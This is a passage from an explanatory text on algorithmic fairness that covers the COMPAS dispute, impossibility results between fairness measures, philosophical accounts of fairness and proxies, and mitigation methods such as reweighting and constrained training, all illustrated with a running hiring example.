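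The classification also groups together measures that have very different effects on imperfect algorithms, the only kind most organisations will ever have. Equalized odds and predictive parity both count as bias-preserving, but, as the previous section showed, only equalized odds prevents the selection gap from exceeding the gap in the records. *Relative notions of fairness* even links equal error rates partly to the view that decision-makers should discount the effects of past injustice, because a group that suffers more wrongful refusals may fall further behind. Conditional demographic parity counts as bias-transforming, but it can also preserve a bias if C is a manager's old performance rating. The test is therefore useful for discovering that a measure relies on the labels, but it is a poor way to rank measures.

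### A procedure for choosing

Since so much depends on the labels, the designer should begin by writing down what the panel believes about the recorded gap, and why. Each belief points to a different measure:

| Belief about the gap | Measure to require | What the designer has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and innocent | Equal opportunity or equalized odds | The label is equally reliable in both groups |
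| False | The same measures, checked against a better label; until there is one, demographic parity | The better label, or the belief that the groups are equal |
| Accurate but unjust, and the panel wants to correct it | Conditional demographic parity or counterfactual fairness | The choice of C, or the causal model |

If the evidence is unclear, someone has to bear the burden of proof. Wachter and colleagues offer a checklist that assumes unjust inequality exists unless someone disproves it or a court has accepted it as justified. Where the law aims to correct such inequality, they recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people. For purely diagnostic tests, they accept bias-preserving measures too. This assumption is sensible for hiring, where a designer who wrongly trusts the records will repeat the managers' discrimination. It is riskier in lending, because of the danger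 of bankruptcy.

The next step is to ask whom each kind of error harms, and how. In hiring, a false negative denies a qualified applicant a job, while a false positive mainly harms the employer, so equal opportunity may be enough. In bail decisions, the positive prediction is that the defendant will reoffend, so a false positive can jail someone who would have done no harm. Equal false positive rates are therefore the priority. *Relative notions of fairness* argues that wrongly releasing people matters less for fairness between groups, because the danger to the public depends on the total number of such errors. This argument is less convincing if the victims mostly live in the same neighbourhoods as the people released. In lending, both errors can hurt the applicant, which is a reason to require equalized odds.

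Equal error rates can also harm groups unequally. The algorithm wrongly rejects 100 people in A and 50 in B, which is 20% of the qualified applicants in each group. If those in A take one month to find another job and those in B take six, group A loses 100 months of work and group B loses 300. The panel might then demand a lower false negative rate for B.

If a doctor or judge will see the scores, the designer should require calibration as well, so that a score of 0.3 means the same for every group. The designer must then check that the organisation can obtain the data for each measure, including outcomes for some of the people it rejects. If the organisation can't obtain the data, it should not promise equal error rates after release.

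Measures that the panel did not choose are also worth reporting, because they can reveal problems that the main one misses. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 341 publications on reducing bias and found that 45% used only one measure. Adding similar measures achieves little, so *Fair Enough* (2021) sorted 30 measures into clusters whose members tend to move together on real data, and suggested using one from each cluster after dropping those that do not respond to changes in the data. The panel should name its main measure before seeing any results, or the company could pick one that its algorithm passes.

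Suppose the hiring panel follows this procedure, and a work test confirms that the managers' records missed 100 capable people in group B, as suspected in the first section. The panel concludes that the gap is partly false and that wrongful rejection is the most serious error. It therefore requires equal opportunity, with the work test as the label, and keeps its limit of 5 percentage points on the difference between false negative rates. The algorithm meets this limit when measured against the managers' records but not against the work test, where its false negative rates are 20% in group A and 37% in group B.

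## Resolving conflicts between measures of fairness

The hiring panel chose equal opportunity, but a critic could object that, according to the managers' records, 80% of the people selected from group A are qualified, compared with 57% of those selected from group B. The panel needs to know whether it could have satisfied this critic too and, if not, how seriously to take the complaint. Researchers studied both questions after a public argument about COMPAS, the US tool for predicting reoffending.

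### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, and its maker, Northpointe, labels scores of 4 or less as low risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 to their later criminal records. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. A false positive is therefore someone who scored above 4 but was not arrested again within two years. Precision is the share of people scoring above 4 who were arrested again in that time.

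| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, score above 4 | 1,369 | 505 |
| Arrested again, score of 4 or less | 532 | 461 |
| Not arrested again, score above 4 | 805 | 349 |
| Not arrested again, score of 4 or less | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
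| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

ProPublica pointed out that both error rates were worse for Black defendants. COMPAS wrongly rated them risky more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated them safe less often. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias on the grounds of predictive parity, since a score above 4 was about equally reliable for both groups. Other defenders of COMPAS pointed to its calibration.

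Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked these claims on the same data and found that both sides were roughly right about the facts. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at thresholds of 4 and above, but its error rates differed across the range of thresholds. When ProPublica's journalists counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be false positives, so the disparity did not depend on the lower threshold that some critics objected to.

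*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that the journalists had made a mistake in assembling their data, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the base rates and the precision but has little effect on the error rates that started the dispute.

### The arithmetic behind the conflict

Chouldechova also showed that COMPAS could not have passed both tests. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for precision. Of the pN people who have the outcome, the algorithm correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR). Each correct positive prediction comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. At a precision of 80%, for example, there is one wrong prediction for every four right ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the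 (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates can be equal only if their base rates are also equal or the algorithm makes no false positive predictions.

The identity also shows how much of a gap comes from the base rates. Across all defendants, COMPAS had a precision of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%. If it had achieved those figures for both Black and white defendants, the false positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points. The actual gap was 21 points. However, the identity holds even for bad labels, and these base rates are shares of people arrested, so they depend partly on where police look.

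In the hiring example, suppose the critic wants precision in group B to reach 80%, as in group A, and the panel insists on keeping the false negative rate at 20% in both. With base rates of 50% and 25%, the false positive rates have to be

A: 1 × 1/4 × 0.8 = 20%
B: 1/3 × 1/4 × 0.8 = 6.7%.

The algorithm could select 50 unqualified people from B instead of 150. An unqualified applicant in A would then be three times as likely to be selected as an unqualified applicant in B. The company could instead equalise precision and the false positive rate by selecting 133 qualified and 33 unqualified people from A. But it would then reject 73% of the qualified people in A, and nobody in B would gain anything.

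Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three fairness conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and people who lack the outcome do too. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

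Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof. Write m₁ for the average score of people with the outcome and m₀ for that of people without it, and suppose that both averages are the same in each group. A calibrated score has an average equal to the group's base rate, so in each group

p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A gives

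p(A) − p(B) = (p(A) − p(B)) × (m₁ − m₀).

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone without it must score 0, which means the predictions must be perfect. If the base rates are equal, both sides are zero and the conflict disappears. The company could then meet all three conditions even by giving everyone the same useless score.

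The theorem applies to any way of producing the scores, including human judgement. A court that abandoned COMPAS and asked judges to estimate the risk would face the same conflict.

### Allowing small differences

Few organisations need rates to match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even meeting the fairness measures approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but they did not work out how close either must be. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues counted the arithmetically possible combinations of error rates and precision. When they allowed each measure to differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

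They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets. When predicting employment in New York, they could satisfy all three measures across sexes and across races for a list of any length. For results in a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rate was 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones, they could not do so at all. Dividing people by sex and race together makes the task harder, because the largest gap in base rates can grow but not shrink.

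These results are encouraging, but Bell and colleagues searched for suitable lists of people using the recorded outcomes, which a real model would have to predict. A fair enough list often exists, but a model may be unable to find it. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, offer a more practical method that adjusts a finished model's predictions to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. In their experiments, it reduced performance only slightly. The conflict may also be absent when an algorithm predicts a quantity, such as income, instead of a yes-or-no outcome. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) identifies conditions under which it disappears and others under which it returns.

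In the hiring example, a tolerance of 5 points is not enough to satisfy all three measures. With A's figures unchanged, the company could let B's precision fall to 75% and its false negative rate to 15%, but B's false positive rate would still be only 9.4%, more than 10 points below A's. A more accurate algorithm would help more than a looser tolerance. If its precision were 90% in A and 87% in B, and its false negative rate were 20% in both, the false positive rates would be 8.9% and 4.0%, and all three measures would differ by less than 5 points between A and B.

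However, passing three measures would not prove that the algorithm is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that no finite list of measures can prove this. If the two groups' data differ in any way, some further comparison of group averages will reveal a difference, even when the base rates are equal. That comparison could be of almost anything, including the average length of applicants' journeys to work. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, but it does not establish which differences matter.

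### Which measures matter morally

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. One side compared people with the same later conduct, and the other compared people with the same score. Choosing between these comparisons requires a further argument about what makes two cases alike.

In 2021, Brian Hedden considered eleven statistical measures and concluded that only calibration is necessary for fairness. Suppose everyone receives a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the marked chance as its score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. If the first room has 12 coins marked 0.75 and 8 marked 0.125, and the second has 10 marked 0.6 and 10 marked 0.4, each room will produce ten heads and ten tails on average.

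In the first room the algorithm predicts heads 12 times and is right nine times. In the second it predicts heads ten times and is right six times. The false positive rate is 30% in the first room and 40% in the second, the false negative rate is 10% and 40%, and the precision is 75% and 60%. The algorithm therefore fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, although the base rates are equal. Yet it uses the best possible evidence about every coin and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it treats anyone unfairly. It is still calibrated, because three quarters of the coins marked 0.75 land heads and the other marks are just as accurate. Hedden thinks an algorithm that violated calibration would be unfair, because the same score would be different evidence for people in different groups.

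This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as unfair in themselves. It shows less about real groups, whose members may have worse prospects because their schools were underfunded. Hiring scores also come from managers' records, whereas the marks on the coins are known to be true. Hedden also claims only that calibration is necessary for fairness, and as the previous section showed, a company can achieve it by giving everyone their group's average score.

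Lily Hu objected in 2025 that calibration does not even guarantee that a score means the same for everyone. Suppose 100 people in group B score 0.6 and 60 of them are qualified, as calibration requires. If 50 of the 100 care for a relative and only 20 of those carers are qualified, a carer with this score has a 0.4 chance of being qualified, while anyone else in the 100 has a 0.8 chance. Only a perfect predictor avoids this for every possible way of grouping people. Benjamin Eva answers that we are likely to care only about socially significant groups, such as those defined by race or sex. That is sensible, but it makes calibration depend on a judgement about society as well as on what counts as good evidence.

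Eva proposes base-rate tracking, which requires each group's average score to reflect its base rate. Every calibrated score meets this requirement, including the coin algorithm's, but so do some absurd ones. In group B, where a quarter of applicants are qualified, the company could give every qualified person a score of 0 and everyone else 1/3. The average would be 0.25, as required, even though every unqualified applicant would rank above every qualified one. Base-rate tracking can therefore be at most one requirement among several.

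Other philosophers focus on the people harmed by mistakes. Hellman considers the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because setting it means deciding how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. A court should weigh these errors in the same way for everyone. Among Black defendants, COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives, a ratio of 1.5. Among white defendants, it made 349 false positives and 461 false negatives, a ratio of 0.8. The difference suggests less concern for Black defendants, but Hellman treats it only as evidence of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. For example, the hiring algorithm has the same error rates in both groups, but its ratio is 100 to 100 in A and 150 to 50 in B.

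Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King reached a similar position in a 2025 paper. They think fairness requires the decision-maker to care equally about each group, and they treat unequal error ratios as prima facie evidence that the decision-maker does not. This is a useful way to handle the COMPAS figures. Northpointe and the courts would have to explain the difference in error ratios, and the base rates explain part of it.

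Robert Long draws a practical conclusion from unequal harm. If mistakes cost one group more than another, he thinks the groups should have different thresholds. A court that wants to minimise harm should detain someone only if their risk exceeds

cost of wrongful detention / (cost of wrongful detention + cost of wrongful release).

Suppose a wrongful release does 3 units of harm. If a wrongful detention does 1 unit, the threshold is 0.25. If it does 2 units, perhaps because the defendant's family has no savings, the threshold rises to 0.4. These harms also vary within a group, so asking each defendant about work and dependants would be more accurate than assuming a group average, and would avoid some of the legal trouble that race-based thresholds are likely to cause.

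Fabian Beigang tries to remove the conflict by comparing only people who match in every respect except the protected trait. In the previous section's example, 600 people in A and 300 in B hold a certificate. We can suppose that every qualified applicant holds it, and match 300 holders and 400 non-holders from A with the same numbers from B. On average, each matched group has 250 qualified people, of whom the algorithm selects 200, and 450 others, of whom it selects 90. The error rates are 20% and the precision is 69% in both groups, so the algorithm satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity.

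Matching is a good test of whether an algorithm treats equally qualified members of A and B differently. But it leaves out 300 people from each group, and the difference in certificates may be what an applicant from an underfunded school is complaining about. Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection. They argue that if society steers men towards mathematics, then studying mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man, so we cannot change only a person's sex and hold their studies fixed.

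Seth Lazar and Jake Stone think the history behind a difference matters. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the organisation could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. The hiring algorithm classifies 80% of each group correctly when judged against the managers' records, but only 74% of B when judged against the work test. Past discrimination by the managers caused the difference and the company could reduce it, so B's applicants have a complaint that the people in Hedden's rooms do not have. People will disagree about what counts as an unreasonable compromise, but Lazar and Stone's view directs the company towards improving the model, whereas it could meet an equal-rates rule by making the model worse for A.

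These positions conflict less than they seem to. Hedden shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair, which is consistent with Lazar and Stone's claim that they are unfair when injustice caused them. Unequal false positive rates are also much less serious if a high score leads to an offer of help instead of jail. A designer can reasonably treat a gap in error rates as something the organisation must explain or fix.

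### Changing the decision instead of the measure

Some critics think this effort addresses the wrong problem. Green and Hu wrote in 2018 that calling a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Green (2022) develops the point in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* by imagining a perfect version of COMPAS that satisfies both calibration and equalized odds. It would still rate 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Broward data as risky, and courts might jail them on that basis. Green attributes the higher risk among Black defendants to oppression, and on this view the tool would punish people for the effects of that oppression.

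Green argues that the dilemma is troubling only because an oppressed group more often has the trait that counts against people and the institution punishes people for having it. Reformers can address either problem. To reduce the difference in risk, a government can expand education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which have reduced crime in studies he cites. To reduce the harm of being judged high-risk, it can detain fewer people or respond to high risk with support. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies with no increase in reoffending.

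Green asks whether an algorithm would help only at this point. An algorithm might help by automatically clearing old criminal records or by directing support to people at high risk. He accepts the ordinary measures of fairness for decisions that neither reflect nor deepen a social hierarchy. He admits that his method is a list of difficult political questions and doesn't prescribe particular reforms.

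Under Green's proposals, someone must still set a threshold. Better schools take years to reduce crime, and a judge has to deal with the defendants who are in court today. Even a court that offers support instead of jail may have 100 places for 300 people. It has to choose among them, and as long as the base rates differ, it can't equalise every measure of fairness. Green does not dispute this, but argues that a mistake now deprives someone of a place on a programme instead of their freedom, which is a large improvement.

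The reply also depends on the assumption that the decision has to be made. A county that no longer detains anyone for a misdemeanour needs no threshold for those cases. A designer usually can't abolish a decision, but before spending months choosing a measure, they can ask whether the organisation could make a wrong decision less harmful. The hiring company, for instance, could let rejected applicants take the work test and apply again within a month.

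### Judging a system by its effects on people's lives

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, makes a different criticism. He thinks most fairness measures serve the decision-maker. In his example, a company uses predicted profits to decide whom to promote. The algorithm passes over Lakisha because it predicts that she will have children, and Jamal because he may have to care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no bias, because the algorithm maximises profits as intended. Predictive parity follows the same logic, since a company that hires less productive people from one group than from another is losing money.

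Kasy also proves that the conflicts between measures fade as decisions approach those of an employer who could see everyone's true productivity. If error rates are close to zero in every group, they are close to equal. What remains is the conflict between profits and the welfare of the people affected. He therefore wants to judge an algorithm by how it changes their lives, with

W = Σ P(x) × [d(x) × E(v(Y) | selected, x) + (1 − d(x)) × E(v(Y) | rejected, x)].

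Here P(x) is the share of applicants with features x, d(x) is the chance that the algorithm selects them, and Y is how well they fare afterwards. The function v gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off, and the sum runs over all combinations of features. An analyst can estimate the averages from past decisions if some people with each set of features were selected and others rejected. Under a strict threshold, everyone with the same features gets the same decision, so the organisation would have to make some decisions at random.

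Suppose, as in the previous section, that rejected people in A take one month to find another job and those in B take six, and that everyone selected keeps the job. The original algorithm gives 500 places to A and 350 to B, which saves 500 + 2,100 = 2,600 months of unemployment. Giving 425 places to each group would save 425 + 2,550 = 2,975 months. None of the measures based on labels would have shown this difference.

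Considering welfare can also bring in effects that a comparison of decisions misses. Patty and Penn's *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* discusses Chicago's traffic cameras. In 2020, households in mostly Black areas received tickets at more than three times the rate of those in mostly white areas. But in 2017, Black residents had been twice as likely as white residents to die in traffic accidents. Judging the cameras therefore requires knowing who pays the fines, how many deaths the cameras prevent, and among whom. Patty and Penn add that people may change their behaviour in response to an algorithm, whereas most fairness measures treat people's traits as fixed.

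Kasy's approach also has problems. His proof is little help with COMPAS, which classified only 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants correctly. An employer that makes the best use of poor information can still have very unequal error rates, so maximising profits doesn't necessarily bring fairness. Someone also has to choose how to measure welfare and whose welfare counts. Bail decisions should take into account the welfare of possible victims, but giving their safety enough weight could justify jailing many harmless people. Some of those people would say they have a right not to be jailed, whatever the effect on total welfare. The formula also still needs a threshold, because the company has to decide how much profit it will give up for a given gain in welfare.

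A designer can use Kasy's question without accepting his whole theory. If two versions of an algorithm both stay within the panel's limits, the panel should prefer the one that leaves people better off.

### Recording what the organisation gave up

When measures conflict, the organisation should write down its choice so that other people can challenge it. Suppose the company improves its algorithm until, measured against the work test, it rejects 20% of the capable applicants in each group and selects 20% of the others. The work test confirms A's base rate of 50% and puts B's at 35%. The algorithm then selects 280 capable people and 130 others from B, so B's precision is 68%, compared with 80% in A. The record might look like this:

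| What to record | Hiring algorithm |
|---|---|
| Measure kept | Equal opportunity, with a limit of 5 points: false negative rates are 20% in both groups |
| Measure given up | Predictive parity: precision is 80% in A and 68% in B |
| Base rates and their source | 50% and 35%, from the work test |
| What equal precision would take | Selecting 70 unsuitable people from B instead of 130, which would cut B's false positive rate from 20% to 10.8% |
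| Who bears the cost | The employer, and capable people in B if managers start to distrust hires from their group |
| Alternatives considered | Better information about B's applicants; a paid trial before the final decision |
| Who decided, and who disagreed | The panel's vote, with its reasons and any dissent |
| When to decide again | When the base rates or the algorithm change, or when a new version could narrow the gap in precision without breaking the limit |

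Bell and colleagues point out that the base rates and tolerances are enough to work out which combinations are arithmetically possible before anyone builds a model. If none is possible, the panel has to give something up.

The fourth row matters most to anyone reviewing the decision, because developers can blame the arithmetic for a gap that their model caused. A reviewer can test that explanation with Chouldechova's identity by entering each group's base rate, holding precision and the false negative rate equal across groups, and comparing the resulting gap in false positive rates with the actual one. For COMPAS, this would have left 5 points of the 21-point gap for Northpointe to explain.

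## Changing the data, the training or the decision rule

The company's algorithm rejects 20% of the people in A who are capable according to the work test, and 37% of those in B. This gap of 17 percentage points is well above the hiring panel's limit of 5, so the company has to change the training data, the training procedure or the way it turns scores into decisions. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), changes to the data work with almost any kind of model but give little guarantee of how much accuracy the model will lose. Changes to the training usually give the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and changes to the decisions avoid the expense of retraining.

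### Removing the protected trait

The simplest change to the data is to delete the protected trait. This works if nothing else in the files reveals it, but in the first section's example, membership of a women's professional association revealed it. COMPAS doesn't use race, yet its error rates differed by race. A designer who also wants to remove proxies has to decide what counts as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts of what makes something a proxy. Two examples show how they differ: a hiring algorithm that marks down graduates of certain women's colleges, and a lending algorithm that uses postcodes, which correlate with race in segregated cities.

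On the simplest account, a proxy is a feature that correlates strongly with the trait. But the presence of a feature can predict the trait even when its absence does not. Nearly all graduates of women's colleges are women, but most women studied elsewhere, so the absence of such a college from a CV is weak evidence of the applicant's sex. In *Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a preference for veterans in public jobs at a time when almost all veterans were men. It declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because the non-veterans included both men and women. A designer who adopts this account must choose how strong a correlation to tolerate, and a strict limit would rule out many useful features.

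On another account, a feature is a proxy for a trait if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the trait. Suppose women's colleges teach programming as well as other colleges do, and their graduates have worse records only because employers rated women lower. Attending a women's college then predicts a worse record only because it correlates with sex, and there would be little point in banning the use of sex while allowing a feature that contributes nothing else. Postcodes are not proxies for race on this account, because they also predict repayment through wealth and income.

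A designer can test whether a feature predicts the outcome only because it correlates with a protected trait. In the earlier example, managers hired 15 of the 50 women who mentioned the association and 15 of the 50 who didn't, so membership doesn't help predict hiring once sex is known. The company could include sex during training, which leaves membership with no weight, then score each applicant once as a man and once as a woman, and average the two scores. Everyone with this profile would get (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45. The company would need to know the sex of past applicants, but not of new ones.

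On the explanatory account, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past injustice against people with the trait. Postcodes count, since housing discrimination helped to segregate cities, and women's colleges probably count too, because many other colleges once refused to admit women. This explains why postcodes seem suspect even when they carry real information about wealth. But the account also covers many other features. As Hellman's example of Darnell showed, discrimination can affect income, credit history and health, and a lender that removed all of them would have little left to predict with.

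Finally, a feature may be a proxy because somebody chose it to select for or against people with the trait. The Supreme Court also relied on this idea in *Feeney*, finding no evidence that Massachusetts had adopted the preference to exclude women. This account covers a lender that picks postcodes to avoid Black borrowers, but not most machine learning, where the training procedure finds the correlation and nobody intends to select on the trait.

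| What makes a feature a proxy | Women's college in hiring | Postcode in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Yes, if it is enough that the graduates are women; no, if most women must be graduates | Depends on how segregated the area is |
| Borrowed predictive value | Yes, if the college predicts nothing once sex is known | No, because it also reflects wealth |
| Origin in past injustice | Probably | Yes |
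| Intention | Only if the employer chose it to exclude women | Only if the lender chose it to exclude a racial group |

The test for borrowed value is the best place to start, because the company can remove a feature that fails it without losing legitimate information. The panel should decide what to do with features like postcodes, because they raise the question of whether to keep or correct an unjust pattern. Whatever the company removes from the model, it should keep the protected trait in a separate file. Without that data, nobody can compare the groups' error rates or use most of the methods below.

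### Whether a trait can be separated from its correlates

These accounts separate sex from the features that correlate with it. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) rejects that separation. It discusses a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it vanished within departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses such cases by separating the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department. This assumes that women's and men's choices of department could change without changing what sex is.

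Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to separating Catholicism from the Pope. The doctrine that the Pope is infallible is part of what Catholicism is, not a cause or an effect of it. An individual Catholic can reject the doctrine, but if the whole Church dropped it, being Catholic would mean something different. They take the same view of men and mathematics: "math is a male-y thing". On this view, an algorithm that rewards mathematics degrees is acting on sex, even if its data has no column for sex.

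They support this by imagining a university that rejects applicants for having attached earlobes. The decision would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would not be discrimination in the sense that worries people when applicants are rejected for their sex, because earlobes have no social significance. If society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be wrong in a different way. Sex discrimination is therefore distinctive because of the same social patterns that the causal method is meant to set aside.

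The argument also casts doubt on counterfactual fairness, which relies on a model of what changing someone's sex would change. It gives good reason not to call an algorithm "blind" to sex just because someone deleted the sex column, but it is less helpful in deciding what to delete. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that acting on a social feature of sex is not always wrong, and that a moral theory has to determine when it is. An engineering firm, for example, may have good reason to want mathematicians.

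*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) replies to an earlier article in which Kohler-Hausmann made a similar case about race. Weinberger defends experiments like the one in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictional CVs with randomly assigned names. White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. The researchers changed a signal of race to what it would probably have been if the applicant had been of another race. They could do this without changing anyone's race or knowing what race ultimately is. Similarly, a dealer could measure how much authenticity affects a painting's price by changing the label, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. The value of authenticity is socially created, but being authentic is still different from being labelled authentic.

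Weinberger accepts that this approach has limits. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. People react differently to a man's smile and a woman's, so this result may not mean that voters had not discriminated against Clinton. A fairer test might have had the actor smile less, but it is hard to say where such adjustments should stop, and the test has no clear meaning when the list of signals to adjust is open-ended.

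A hiring algorithm that reads a form is closer to the CV experiment than to the debate, since the designer can list every input. The designer still has to decide which inputs to change together. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) object that Weinberger has to treat names, universities and neighbourhoods as mere signals of race, which means rejecting the view of race that created the problem. They propose treating race as a summary of more detailed features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. A researcher then has to state which features make up race and check whether changing different ones has similar effects. For example, replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, may affect callbacks differently from replacing Greg with Jamal. If so, someone has to decide how to combine the results.

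The two sides partly agree. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, which also criticises causal studies of race, accepts that researchers can test for discrimination if they defend a theory of what race is and what treatment is fair. The hiring company would therefore need to record whether the panel regards each feature as part of the protected trait or as a legitimate qualification, and why. To turn a woman's application into a man's, testers would change the name and remove the women's association. They would leave the mathematics degree unchanged only if the panel had agreed that the job needs it.

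### Reweighting the records

Instead of deleting information, the company can make some records count for more than others during training. Kamiran and Calders proposed giving each record with group S = s and label Y = y the weight

w(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y).

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it. In the example, 750 of the 2,000 applicants are recorded as qualified. If that were unrelated to group, each group would have 375 of them:

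| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 500 | 375 | 0.75 | 375 |
| A, unqualified | 500 | 625 | 1.25 | 625 |
| B, qualified | 250 | 375 | 1.50 | 375 |
| B, unqualified | 750 | 625 | 0.83 | 625 |

The weighted base rate is now 375/1,000, or 37.5%, in both groups, and no labels have changed. The training procedure multiplies each record's squared error by its weight, so a mistake about a qualified person in B counts twice as much as one about a qualified person in A.

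If the model is flexible and its features reveal people's groups, reweighting lowers a score of 0.625 to 0.5 for an applicant in A and raises a score of 0.36 to 0.5 for an applicant in B. With a threshold of 0.5, this has the same effect as keeping the ordinary model and setting its threshold at 0.625 for A and 0.36 for B.

Reweighting helps if the gap in the records is false, but does harm if the gap is real and innocent. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested it on 3,000 simulated datasets in which 7–14% of people had a condition and the labels were accurate. Reweighting brought the groups' false negative rates closer together, partly by missing more cases in the group where the condition was more common. The effect was worst when that group was also a minority. Its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases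 per 10,000 members, which accounted for roughly three quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap in false negative rates would have concluded that reweighting had worked.

In the researchers' example of postpartum depression, the effect of reweighting depends on whether the labels are accurate. If the illness is more common in a minority group and doctors record it accurately, reweighting will lower the group's predicted risk and leave more women untreated. If doctors screen these women less often and miss cases, the group will look healthier than it is, and reweighting may partly correct the error.

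The hiring panel believes that the gap is only partly false, so the standard weights would overcorrect. Since the work test puts B's real base rate at 35%, the company could leave A's records alone and weight B's qualified records by 350/250 = 1.4 and its unqualified records by 650/750 = 0.87, which makes the weighted base rates 50% and 35%. This doesn't identify the 100 capable people whom managers recorded as unqualified. It gives more weight to the capable people whom managers recognised, which will help the other 100 only if they have similar features.

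Reweighting suits a company that trains its own model and has no better labels for most of its records. The model must also be able to use the weights, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out. Ionescu and colleagues cite a study in which reweighting made decision trees fairer on several measures but did not help a method that classifies people by their nearest neighbours in the data. Amsterdam reweighted the training data for its welfare fraud algorithm, and a later section on testing describes the results. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists other ways of changing the data, such as altering some labels or transforming the features.

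### Training under a fairness constraint

Ordinary training looks for the formula r with the smallest average error. A company can add the panel's limit to that search:

minimise (1/N) Σ L(r(x), y)
subject to |FNR(A) − FNR(B)| ≤ 0.05.

Here N is the number of records, L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared error, and FNR is the false negative rate after applying the threshold. Another version puts the gap into the total to be minimised:

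(1/N) Σ L(r(x), y) + λ × |FNR(A) − FNR(B)|.

The number λ sets how much accuracy the company will give up to close the gap. Suppose one model misclassifies 23% of applicants with a gap of 17 points, and another misclassifies 25% with a gap of 3 points. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.247 and 0.253, so the procedure picks the more accurate model. If λ is 0.2, they are 0.264 and 0.256, so it picks the fairer one. The constraint is easier for a panel to supervise, because a limit of 5 points is easier to debate than a value of λ.

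A related method trains a second model to predict the protected trait from the first model's output. Training adjusts the first model to predict the label well while making the second model predict the trait badly, which reduces the information about the trait in the first model's output.

The constraint depends on accurate labels. If the labels came from the managers' records, training under this constraint would change nothing, because according to those records the original algorithm already rejects 20% of qualified people in each group. The company needs work test results for some of the people in its training data, with enough results from each group that the procedure doesn't fit chance patterns in the sample.

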